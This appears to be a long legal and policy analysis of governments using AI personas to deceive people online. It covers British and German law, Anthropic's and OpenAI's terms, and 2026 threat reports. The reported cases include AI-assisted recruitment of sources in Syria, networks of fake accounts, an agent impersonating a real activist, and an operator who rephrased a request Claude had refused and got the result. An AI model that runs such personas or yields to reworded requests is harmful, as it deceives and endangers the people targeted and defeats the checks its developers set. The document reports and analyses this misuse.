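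GCHQ responded to the leaks with its standard statement that all its work is authorised, necessary and proportionate. For operations abroad, a minister can authorise acts under the Intelligence Services Act 1994. The Home Office advises that the agency then does not need a RIPA authorisation unless it has specific reasons to expect that part of the activity will take place in the British Islands and fall outside the minister's authorisation. Anonymity online can therefore affect which rules apply, because it can hide where a person is. The same is true under the American presumption that a person of unknown location is foreign.

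### The 2008 German ruling

Germany's domestic intelligence services, called offices for the protection of the constitution, watch groups they suspect of threatening the democratic order. In February 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the service in North Rhine-Westphalia secretly search computers and monitor the internet. The ruling (1 BvR 370/07) is famous for creating a right to the confidentiality of one's computer, but it also briefly discusses officials who communicate under a cover identity.

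The court held that an official may read a public website, subscribe to an open mailing list or watch an open chatroom without interfering with anybody's fundamental rights. Compiling and analysing what the official finds can interfere with those rights, in which case the service needs a statute that permits it. Entering a private chatroom with a stolen password interferes with the privacy of telecommunications, but using a password that a member willingly gave to someone working for the service does not.

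The Federal Constitutional Court held that an official does not interfere with someone's rights merely by talking to them under a false name, but does by exploiting their legitimate trust in the official's identity and motives to obtain personal data they would not otherwise give. But the judges thought that most trust between strangers online does not deserve this protection, because people cannot check one another's identity. They applied this even to a forum whose members have talked for a long time and formed an "online community". Members know that the others may not be who they say they are, so their trust that they are not talking to the state is not protected.

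### The 2022 Bavarian ruling

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on undercover officers in *Bavarian Protection of the Constitution Act* (2022), case 1 BvR 1619/17. The complainants belonged to organisations that Bavaria's domestic intelligence service was watching. The court repeated its 2008 test but said that undercover officers who investigate such groups almost always exploit legitimate trust, because members would hardly confide in someone they knew to be an official.

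They also explained how to judge the severity of an intrusion. An officer who attends a general meeting once a month intrudes much less than one in daily contact with a small circle. The intrusion grows with the length of the deployment, the depth of the relationships and the amount the target reveals. It is especially severe when the target does not belong to the group under investigation. The longer an operation lasts, the stronger the reasons for it must be.

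The Federal Constitutional Court concluded that an independent body outside the service must approve an undercover deployment in advance, unless the deployment is brief and unlikely to create trust, and must reapprove longer deployments at intervals. The body need not be a court, but the service must give it a reasoned application and it must make its own assessment. Bavarian law required none of this, nor did it set adequate thresholds or say whom officers could target. Until Bavaria replaced the rules, the court generally limited deployments to six months. Bavaria amended the law in 2023, according to *Bavarian Secret Service Act*, a page by GFF, the civil rights group behind the complaint. The Bundestag's research service noted that the court's reasoning could also apply to federal intelligence law.

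### Does the 2008 reasoning hold for AI?

If the 2008 passage applies, an AI persona in a forum often interferes with nobody's rights, and the service needs neither a specific statute nor outside approval. The service may need both under the 2022 ruling. Which one applies depends on when the trust formed in an online acquaintance deserves protection.

The 2008 judges relied on the fact that people online could not check who they were talking to. That was a good description of an anonymous forum, but it fits many current relationships badly, because people now ask for pictures and video, look through years of posts, and use platforms that verify some identities. A target who asks for a selfie video and gets one has made the check the court assumed was impossible. If the state faked the video, it can hardly argue that the target should have known better. JSOC asked for the ability to fake that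 kind of evidence in its 2024 request.

German judges have room to reject the argument that AI has made online trust even less reasonable because everybody knows a stranger may be a program. Their test is whether trust *deserves* protection, and accepting the argument would let the state reduce people's legal protection simply by deceiving more of them. The 2008 passage also stated a general rule that allowed exceptions. A months-long private conversation in which the target reveals things about their health or family is more like the close relationships in the 2022 ruling than a discussion forum. A program can write every day without effort, so its conversations could easily reach the severe end of the court's scale.

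The 2022 exception for brief contact could cause more trouble, because a service could let a program hold thousands of short conversations, none of which creates trust, and claim that no single one needs approval. The 2008 remarks on compiling public information partly answer this, since storing and analysing all those conversations together could itself be an interference.

Bavaria's law defined undercover officers as members of the service's staff, which leaves out software much as RIPA does. The constitutional position is clearer, because the same judges held that it made no difference that Bavaria's informants are not state employees. The service recruits them, works with them and receives their information. The same is true of a program that a service deploys. A German service may not interfere with rights unless a law permits it, so a gap in the statute would bar an AI persona that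 exploits legitimate trust. In Britain, such a gap leaves the agency exposed to a lawsuit.

In 2022 the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that German federal and state services had hundreds of "virtual agents" posing as extremists online, and had to coordinate to avoid investigating one another. Officers ran these accounts, and some posted extremist material to seem credible. The accounts were meant to collect intelligence, but the posts may also have encouraged real extremists.

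### The German reform of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed a large reform of intelligence law. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) reports that the federal domestic service may now use AI to analyse data and, for the first time, may act against particular threats as well as collect information. It may disable weapons, block data streams in a cyberattack and slip false information to the people involved. Officials could use an AI persona to pass on the false information, and the persona would then do more than collect intelligence.

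Critics attacked the law before and after the vote. Leisegang (2026) reported in *„Ich habe noch nie eine Vorschrift gesehen, die so offensichtlich verfassungswidrig ist“* that experts at a parliamentary hearing called the plans unconstitutional and the oversight inadequate. Bäcker (2026), who had represented the complainants in the Bavarian case, argued in *So etwas tut ein Rechtsstaat nicht* that the new powers to act undercut basic standards of the rule of law to an unprecedented degree. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) criticised the AI powers in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?* and found it hard to understand why the law controls the foreign and domestic services differently when, in their view, the domestic one deserves stricter control.

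The power to act also weakens a premise of the 2022 ruling. The Federal Constitutional Court allowed domestic services to begin surveillance on weaker grounds than the police need, partly because the law at the time did not let the services follow it up with action of their own. A service that can plant false information in a group it has infiltrated is more like the police, and complainants will probably argue that it should meet stricter conditions.

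Neither Britain nor Germany seems to have published a rule or ruling on conversations that software conducts, and the EU's AI Act does not cover them because it excludes national security.

### Who outside the agency must agree first

| Who runs the persona | Must someone independent approve before contact begins? |
|---|---|
| British police | No, but a Judicial Commissioner must approve an extension past twelve months |
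| British intelligence agency | No, though a minister signs some operations abroad |
| Council in England or Wales | Yes, a magistrate |
| German domestic intelligence service | Yes, unless the contact is brief and unlikely to create trust |
| US intelligence agency or the FBI | No, officials within the executive branch decide |

British ministers rejected prior judicial approval during the debates on the 2021 Act, arguing that decisions about a source require close knowledge of that person's character and circumstances, which a handler has and a judge does not. This argument is reasonable for an informant in a drug gang, whose safety may depend on a quick decision, but much weaker for a program, which is in no danger and whose instructions a judge can read.

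The Bavarian case included a similar argument, that outsiders lack the experience to assess intelligence work. The Federal Constitutional Court answered that a service should be able to explain its suspicions well enough for an outsider to judge whether they are plausible, and that one that cannot has probably not met the legal threshold. Secrecy did not rule out outside review either, because Germany already had a commission that reviews wiretaps in secret.

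Outside approval has limits because reviewers depend on the application. Wilson's case shows how much an application can leave out, and an AI persona may behave differently from its description. Repeated review helps, since at each renewal the reviewer can compare the application with the conversations that followed. That takes time, and the German court also required the legislature to give the reviewing body enough staff and resources. A service that went from hundreds of false accounts to tens of thousands would need a much larger reviewing body, or reviewers would end up approving batches of personas they had no time to read.

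## What Anthropic and OpenAI allow national security customers to do

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires approval from outside the intelligence service before most undercover deployments begin. American law has no such requirement for collection abroad. But an AI persona that talks needs a language model, and unless the agency runs its own copy, the company that supplies the model can refuse to allow this use. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, use that power differently, according to the terms they have published. Anthropic bans AI personas for all customers but reserves the right to make private exceptions for governments. OpenAI lets the US military use its models for any lawful purpose except a few listed uses, which do not include running personas.

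### Anthropic's rules for everyone

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits anything to its model Claude, including through a cloud provider or another company's product. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, and several of its bans would cover a state-run persona.

One rule, in the section on disinformation, bars customers from creating fake personas to mislead audiences about where content comes from or "to convince people they are interacting with a human when they are not". The second part applies even to a persona that corresponds with only one person, so an intelligence officer could not avoid the rule by arguing that one person is not an audience.

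A new section on deceptive campaigns repeats the ban and gives sockpuppets and bots that claim to be human as examples. Customers also may not build or sell tools for creating sockpuppet accounts. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had seen propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts for influence operations. The section's rule against hiding who sponsors a message applies only to messages meant to sway the public or officials. The ban on fake personas has no such limit, so it also covers a persona that only asks questions.

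Anthropic's policy applies its surveillance rules to the information a persona gathers. Customers may not target or track a person without consent by monitoring their online activities, communications or associations, whether live or by analysing data they already hold. An account that reads a forum to follow one member would break this rule even if it never sent a message. Software that summarises the forum's overall discussion might not, because Anthropic allows aggregated or anonymised analysis.

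Anthropic also forbids social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. It bars customers from getting around other platforms' terms, such as Meta's ban on fake accounts. Any consumer-facing chatbot must tell people at the start of a chat that it is an AI, which would defeat the purpose of a persona posing as a human.

The same rules apply to police. If Massive Blue ran Overwatch on Claude, it would break most of the rules above, and Anthropic specifically bans monitoring in law enforcement investigations. Jason, the invented 14-year-old, would also fall under a ban on content designed to impersonate a minor. Anthropic lists such content as a way of helping people who groom children. Police want Jason for the opposite purpose, but the rule has no exception for decoys.

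Anthropic can now suspend customers on suspicion of breaking its rules, whereas its previous policy let it do so if it learned of a violation (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). The change could affect covert customers more than most. An agency that opened an account through a front company would look to Anthropic much like a fraudster running fake profiles, and Anthropic could close the account without finding out whose it was.

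### The missing "legal right"

Rijo counts five versions of Anthropic's usage policy since September 2023. The first, Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), already banned posing as a human and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, barred customers from impersonating real entities or creating fake personas to mislead others about the origin of content "without consent or legal right". Anthropic kept that phrase in the 2025 revision and removed it in November 2026.

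An agency's lawyer could have read Anthropic's old wording as an exemption for states. A British police officer with written authorisation under RIPA has about the clearest legal right to pose as someone else that the law ever gives. An American officer's claim is weaker, because the law on collection abroad mostly doesn't restrict him but doesn't grant him much either. On this reading, Anthropic would have followed each government's own law, so the states with the loosest rules on deception would have had the most freedom to use Claude to deceive people.

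Alternatively, the phrase may have had nothing to do with spies. A real company can consent to a customer speaking in its name, but no one can consent on behalf of an invented engineer. "Legal right" could then mean something like a licence to use a brand. The 2024 text supports either reading.

Under its privacy heading, the 2024 policy also banned using Claude's output to make someone believe they were communicating with a person when they were not. This ban had no qualifier, so legal authority never excused using Claude to converse as a persona. At most, legal authority excused an officer who had Claude write a life story or polish some posts and then held the conversations himself.

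Dropping the phrase changed less than it seems, but it did close a gap. A state with full legal authority to run personas can no longer argue that the general policy allows them, so it needs a contract. Anthropic describes most of the 2026 changes as clarifications of existing rules. If this was one of them, the company never thought legal authority was enough by itself.

### Exceptions for governments

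Anthropic's policy has contained the same sentence about governments since 2024. Under it, Anthropic may agree different limits with some government customers, fitted to each one's "public mission and legal authorities", if it judges that the contract and its safeguards do enough to prevent harm. Anthropic decides how much weight to give a customer's legal authority. The company does not promise to publish these contracts, and the sentence does not limit them to the United States. It covers only government customers, so a surveillance firm that sells to police would have to follow the general policy unless a government's contract also covered its work.

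Anthropic described one set of exceptions in its mid-2024 announcement *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Selected agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. All other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at the second of Anthropic's safety levels, which then included all its models.

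Intelligence services distinguish collection from analysis, which means working out what the collected information shows. A persona is a means of collection. Under this exception, the unit running Tomas, the invented engineer in the drone-building forum, could give Claude six months of the forum's messages and ask who seems to be supplying the motors. The unit could not have Claude write the questions Tomas asks the members. In practice the two overlap, because a useful analysis often ends with a suggestion about what to ask next, and an officer can paste that suggestion into the chat. Claude would then be helping to run Tomas, and it is hard to say at which message that started.

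The announcement introduces these exceptions with the words "For example", and people who follow Anthropic disagree about what other exceptions it could make. Its defenders cite the sentence about all other restrictions, which they read as ruling out contracts for disinformation and similar uses. Critics answer that the sentence describes one set of contracts, given as an example, and that Anthropic could have signed others. They add that in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon the company named only two uses it would never allow, so it may be willing to negotiate the rest. The defenders reply that a company can refuse many uses without having said it would never allow them.

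The critics have the stronger argument about the wording, since an example doesn't exclude other cases. There is also some evidence that Anthropic went further than its example. AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access* reports that defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations as well as intelligence analysis. Planning an operation is hard to describe as foreign intelligence analysis. But nothing public suggests that Anthropic has agreed to the use of personas, and agreeing to help plan operations does not imply that it has.

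### What federal buyers sign

Anthropic's 2025 *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government buyers, which covers sales through the reseller Carahsoft, requires agencies without a special contract to follow the general Usage Policy and cooperate with reasonable requests to verify how they use Claude. A new version of the policy generally does not apply to an existing order unless the agency buys more during the order's term, and an agency can negotiate over a change it considers material. An agency that ordered on these terms in the summer of 2026 could therefore still be under the wording that includes "legal right".

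The same document has an interpretation clause under which "for example" is "not limiting". The clause applies only to that contract, not to a company announcement, but it shows how Anthropic's lawyers use the phrase.

Anthropic would also find it harder to cut off a federal agency than an ordinary customer. It may suspend an agency for a breach, as far as the law permits, but it promises to keep performing the contract while a dispute under the terms is being resolved. Agencies can also use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and Anthropic's terms state that this gives it no access to the customer's account or content there. Anthropic would learn of a persona on such a system only if the cloud provider or the agency told it, or if somebody leaked the information. The model might refuse the request, but it would not report it.

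### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified systems at the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It published some of the clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the models for "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI's three red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit systems. None of the published clauses mentions fake accounts, impersonation or hiding that a machine is talking.

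A unit that wants to use OpenAI's models for a persona therefore only has to ask whether the persona is lawful. For collection abroad, US law requires little more than approval by the department's own officials. OpenAI's clause on intelligence requires the handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the main surveillance statutes, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives that call for a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The department must already follow all of these. Tomas could run entirely on OpenAI's model in a drone forum without American members.

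Americans get more protection. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition that forbids the department to use the system intentionally for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence clarifies that this ban covers deliberately tracking or monitoring them, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. If an American turns up in the drone forum, these sentences may be stricter than the Pentagon's manual, which lets a unit deliberately collect information about an American for an authorised mission. But the first sentence covers only domestic surveillance and the second omits the word "domestic", so lawyers could argue either way about whether the ban protects an American on a foreign forum. A unit that presumes anyone whose location is unknown to be a foreigner could also say that it never meant to monitor an American.

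The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The National Security Agency intercepts communications, but the phrase presumably also covers the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs human sources. JSOC is not on the executive order's list of intelligence agencies, so its intelligence staff can probably use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

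Executive Order 12333 is a weak basis for a contract because a president can rewrite it alone. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which fixes the version that applies, but no date for the executive order.

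OpenAI relies on technical safeguards as much as on contract wording. It supplies its models only through the cloud, where it runs its own safety systems, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses). Some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearances and stay involved. OpenAI argues that this protects its red lines better than a usage policy alone, which it says other developers have relied on. OpenAI would probably be better placed than Anthropic to notice a persona, but the classifiers are meant to check that the department stays within the red lines, and a foreign persona does not cross any of them. OpenAI also keeps full discretion over its safety systems, so in principle it could train the model never to claim to be human. The published clauses do not settle what happens if the safety systems block something lawful. An employee with a clearance who objected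 to a persona could not tell the public about it.

OpenAI has a separate policy for its ordinary customers. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reports that it restricts the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may still allow legal monitoring. Because a state can authorise its own monitoring, "unauthorized" has much the same effect on an agency as "without legal right" did in Anthropic's old policy.

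### The 2026 dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, wording that OpenAI accepted, but Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a procurement law meant to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates the designation to 27 February. OpenAI, which signed its own deal that day, said it had told the government that it opposed the designation.

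Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures later that month, and in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional. They concerned the government's powers over its suppliers and did not decide what a model may be used for.

Neither of Anthropic's red lines in the dispute concerns personas used abroad, and AI Spectrum India reports that the company supported lawful foreign intelligence throughout. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic would refuse to let a foreign intelligence unit run a persona, though it might still refuse under its general policy.

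The principle at stake would still affect personas. If a government can insist that suppliers allow every lawful use, it can override Anthropic's ban on deceiving people as well as its ban on domestic surveillance, and little law restricts such deception in collection abroad. While a designation is in force, the Pentagon also has little reason to care what Anthropic's terms allow, since it is trying to stop using Claude. Anthropic has not softened its general rules in response. Its policy that took effect in November 2026, more than eight months after the designation, has the stricter wording on personas and the same clause on tailored contracts.

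### Google, xAI and models anyone can run

Google's public rules are closer to Anthropic's. Its generative AI policy, as revised in December 2024, bans deceptively impersonating someone, deceptively claiming that a human alone created AI-generated content, and monitoring people without their consent. Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, and a government would say that its intelligence work always meets that test.

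The contracts seem to matter more than the public rules. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted an "all lawful use" standard for its Grok models in classified systems. In April The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement on similar terms. Neither contract is public in full. If the reports are right, by spring 2026 the Pentagon had three suppliers that would let its own lawyers decide whether it could run personas abroad.

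An intelligence unit could also run a model itself. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy that no company can monitor or switch off. The licence for Meta's Llama models bans passing off their output as human and impersonating another individual without "consent, authorization, or legal right". Meta also banned military use, but in November 2024 it made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. OpenAI published its own open-weight models, the gpt-oss series, in August 2025 under a licence that imposes almost no conditions on use. A unit could therefore use an OpenAI model without the safety systems that OpenAI runs in its cloud.

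An agency would give up some quality by doing this, but perhaps not much for this purpose. In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute Turing tests, the open-weight LLaMa-3.1-405B passed as the human almost as often as GPT-5, a newer model available only through OpenAI. Meta released that Llama model in July 2024, three months before The Intercept published JSOC's request. The test conversations were short, though, and a weaker model's shortcomings may be more obvious in a persona that has to remember a friendship for two months.

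### The 2024 request under each set of terms

JSOC asked for pictures, video and sound of invented people that could get past platforms' checks. Claude mainly produces text and code, so most of that is outside what it does. A supplier could still use Claude to write the software that builds the personas, but Anthropic bans that under its rule on tools for creating sockpuppets. Getting past a platform's identity checks would be a separate violation. Anthropic's ban on fake personas has no exception for gathering information.

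Parts of the request, as worded, would have had a better chance under Anthropic's rules in October 2024. A lawyer could have argued that JSOC had a legal right to create fake personas, and because the request did not mention conversation, the unqualified ban on posing as a human might not have applied. That argument would have failed once the unit let Claude answer someone's message.

OpenAI's agreement appears to permit the request. Breaking a platform's real-name rule is not in itself a crime in the United States, so a purpose can be lawful even though Facebook forbids it. The published clauses don't define "the AI System", so it is unclear whether the agreement covers OpenAI's image and video generators. JSOC could also have used StyleGAN, the face generator it named in its request, without relying on a company to run it, because Nvidia had published the code.

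| Terms | The persona in the 2024 request | A persona that also chats as a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general policy since November 2026 | Barred | Barred |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Arguable, if the unit had a "legal right" | Barred |
| Anthropic's published intelligence exception | Barred, though Claude may analyse what a persona collects | Barred |
| A private Anthropic contract | Unknowable | Unknowable |
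| OpenAI's 2026 agreement | Permitted abroad if lawful | Permitted abroad if lawful, unless OpenAI's safety systems stop it |
| Google's and xAI's classified contracts, as reported | Probably permitted abroad | Probably permitted abroad |
| An open-weight model | Depends on the licence, which nobody can easily enforce | The same |

The private contracts make the rows above them uncertain, because a reader can know exactly what Anthropic forbids a marketing firm to do without knowing what it has allowed a particular agency.

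### Who should decide

One argument for leaving these limits to companies is that few others apply when an American agency collects information abroad. The supplier may be the only party outside government that learns of the plan before anyone is deceived. Developers also know things that a buyer may not, such as how often the model stops following its instructions during a long conversation. They have their own interests to protect, because people who learn that the Pentagon uses Claude to pose as an engineer may trust it less when it helps them with a tax form. Companies are also generally free to turn down work they find objectionable.

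Foreigners have a particular stake in this. The members of the drone forum cannot vote in American elections, and most American surveillance rules do not protect them. Rules like Anthropic's, which apply no matter who is being deceived, are among the few that do.

The argument against company restrictions is about legitimacy. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board. If Congress has decided that intelligence collection does not need a presidential finding, it is odd for an AI company's policy team to forbid it. The company can also change its rules at will, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy four times in just over three years. Private exceptions make this worse because they let a company secretly choose which governments may use its model to deceive people. OpenAI takes roughly this side when it writes that the only good way forward requires close collaboration between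 AI developers and the democratic process.

Suppose Tomas has spent four months with a frightened young man who knows where the motors come from, and the supplier suspends the account because a classifier has flagged a network of fake profiles. The young man loses his only contact, perhaps on the day he most needs an answer. A government that runs human sources cannot easily accept a supplier that can cut them off like this, and it would be right to insist on at least a handover period.

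The argument that companies should let elected governments decide is strongest where elected officials have actually made a decision. A company that refused to supply a persona that had met Germany's conditions, a statute and outside approval, would be putting its own judgment above a fairly demanding public one. The argument is much weaker for an American contract that allows "all lawful purposes". Congress made its exemption for collection in 1991, and it has not voted on software that can hold a thousand conversations. In practice, the department's lawyers decide what the phrase allows, and their advice is usually secret.

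Refusal also has limited effect, because any agency that wants a persona badly enough can run an open-weight model on its own computers. A developer that refuses may only move the persona to where no company's staff or classifiers will see it. This makes OpenAI's choice to stay involved easier to defend, though its published red lines give the people involved no basis for objecting to personas used abroad.

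A supplier can set conditions on a sale instead of refusing it, and Anthropic's clause on tailored contracts already allows this. A contract could require the log that JSOC's request left out, require a named officer to approve each new group, and forbid any use on Americans. If only three or four companies could supply the best models, any of them could insist on these terms.

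## State personas in the 2026 threat reports

AI developers and social media platforms publish threat reports on misuse of their services that they found and stopped. The 2026 reports are the best public evidence of how governments now use AI personas. Most of the personas in them served influence operations. Operators collecting information mainly used AI to read, sort and summarise, and only one clearly used it to win over sources in conversation.

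The fullest of the 2026 threat reports is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026. Its influence chapter has nine cases. Anthropic ties four of them to governments or state media (two Russian, one Iranian, one from the United Arab Emirates) and the other five to commercial firms, local political operators and an exiled opposition movement. Its surveillance chapter, which covers intelligence collection, has ten cases. Four come from China, four from Iran and one from Mali, and the tenth concerns a surveillance vendor. Anthropic picked cases that were notable or new, so the counts do not measure how common each kind of misuse is.

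### Recruiting sources in Syria

In the case closest to a traditional spy's persona, an operator working in Chinese tried to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army, and offered them money for reports on the units. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, and the Chinese government designates these units as terrorists.

The operator had used other software to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, which presumably required accounts inside some of them. Claude turned the messages into structured Chinese data, matched identities across platforms and profiled people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, pressure that works only with help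 from security services inside China. Claude then scored the candidates, drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator also had it play an Arabic-speaking consultant who reviewed the dialect, military vocabulary and psychology of the deception.

A human seems to have conducted the conversations over several days, using Claude for coaching and interpreting. The model mainly helped with language. The operator kept up a credible correspondence without knowing any Arabic, whereas staff at JTRIG, the British unit, complained in 2011 that they lacked Arabic speakers. The operation depended on choosing a few people well, although much of the worry about AI personas is about how many there are.

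Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic does not say how it noticed the accounts, whether anyone in Syria agreed to inform, or whether anyone warned the people the operator had approached. Meta has warned people whom surveillance firms may have targeted, but this would be harder for a model developer, which may have only a nickname and a translated message.

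### S2T's synthetic accounts

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was working for or on behalf of S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, the company whose leaked brochure offered "avatars" to the Colombian military. The operator was building a system to classify social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Claude received about 25 posts at a time and estimated each author's location, political leaning and demographic group, with a confidence rating. The system also produced briefings in formal Arabic, which suggests government customers in the Gulf.

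Anthropic also found more than 255 synthetic accounts. The operator had Claude write posts for invented people in Persian, Arabic, English and German, some for the Iranian government and some against it. Anthropic thinks S2T was building a stock of fake accounts, and that the posts might have helped the accounts gain people's trust before infiltrating private groups, as the brochure described. But some of the posts may have been test data for the classifier, since Anthropic's list of the account names describes them as part of a "synthetic training corpus". The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no sign that S2T had used its later stages on real targets. Anthropic does not say how it discovered the operator's account.

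The purpose was mixed, because the briefings measured opinion, which is collection, but also recommended counternarratives, which belong to influence.

### Watching dissidents without a persona

Most of the Chinese surveillance cases needed no conversation with the targets. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents, and a police academy student used it to name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Claude refused one request in this case, but the operator rephrased it and got the result. A state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In another operation, a single operator replaced what Anthropic describes as a team of analysts and compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Presbyterians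 and Falun Gong practitioners.

All of this is at the reading end of the scale from reading to recruiting, where AI seems to have saved states the most work so far. A persona becomes useful when the information is not public.

People monitored for intelligence can also be targeted by personas in influence operations. The police unit collected intelligence by monitoring the account of Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, who publishes footage of protests inside China. Separately, in June 2026 OpenAI banned the operators of an influence operation meant to harass critics. They posed online as Chinese immigrants in the United States and asked ChatGPT for insults to direct at Li, which it refused to write.

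### Influence with some collection attached

The UAE case was an influence operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. Its operator ran about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts and impersonated a real Swiss organisation to publish human rights reports written for the state. The operator also had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. Anthropic found the account through its own investigations. Its description of the outcome is inconsistent. The overview lists testimony delivered in a live session, but in the case description Anthropic says it could not confirm that any testimony reached its audience.

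This operator also collected information, compiling files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on journalists. Anthropic does not report that any fake account talked to them to obtain it.

The case that came closest to letting software run a persona involved people aligned with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, rather than a state. They had an AI agent clone a real activist's Telegram account. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved. The operators turned roughly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations into psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic classes this as influence, but an intelligence service would consider the profiling intelligence collection. The method requires a real person's history and contacts, which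 a service would have if it had seized a dissident's phone.

### A sham institute and seven invented journalists

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported two influence operations, a Russian one it named "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it named "Bogus Bylines". Both used an invented organisation or profession to hide the state's role from the audience.

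The Russian operators worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They set up the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in the region. They appear to have controlled it through an invented woman, named as Mia Clark in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The center hired people in Latin America, who apparently did its research in good faith without knowing that they worked for Russians. Much of what the center published was these employees' own work, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

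Clark therefore deceived her staff more thoroughly than she deceived anyone else. Nothing shows that the operators used the staff's research as intelligence, but an agency that wanted information about a country could employ people there in the same way, and a persona that pays their salaries could ask for weekly reports without arousing suspicion.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict in their names. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes the journalists as Western. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names, including republished ones, in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft the pitches and write batches of comments in English and Persian. An editor who accepted a pitch had corresponded with a false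 identity, but the operators' aim was to publish articles rather than collect intelligence.

OpenAI had found a similar front in August. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed to have an address in Israel and experts such as Noam Chomsky. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

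AI did not invent the false front, and OpenAI wrote that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

### AI agents running the accounts

A New York Times investigation in September 2026 found operators who had automated much more of their work. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary (2026), groups in China, Iran and Israel downloaded Chinese open-source models and built agents on them. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false information about politics and current events, and coordinated the messages. US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign. American intelligence agencies and outside experts traced the activity to state-backed Chinese and Iranian groups and to two private Israeli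 firms.

One of the firms, IntelEye, was founded in Tel Aviv by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to run about 1,000 fake accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that the company does not run influence campaigns and was researching how people could misuse poorly protected models. He also said that it had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had not raised engagement much. Posting on both sides is consistent with either a test or an attempt to inflame an argument, but even a test deceives the real users who reply.

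All of these count as influence operations, though IntelEye objects. With the nine reported by Anthropic and the two in OpenAI's October report, there are at least fifteen influence cases, compared with ten collection cases. Among those ten, only the Syrian operator demonstrably used AI to persuade sources. Of the other nine, only S2T was preparing personas. Influence is more visible than collection, so the true ratio could be quite different.

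### How far the messages travelled

Anthropic and OpenAI rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to six. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, devised the scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | Operations |
|---|---|
| One | A Kenyan operator's batches of pro-government posts |
| Two | A French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites; a Turkish firm's election platform in Malaysia; the MEK-aligned operation |
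| Three | The Iranian state institutions; a fake-news operation in Bangladesh; the UAE network; the Burke Institute, at the lower end |
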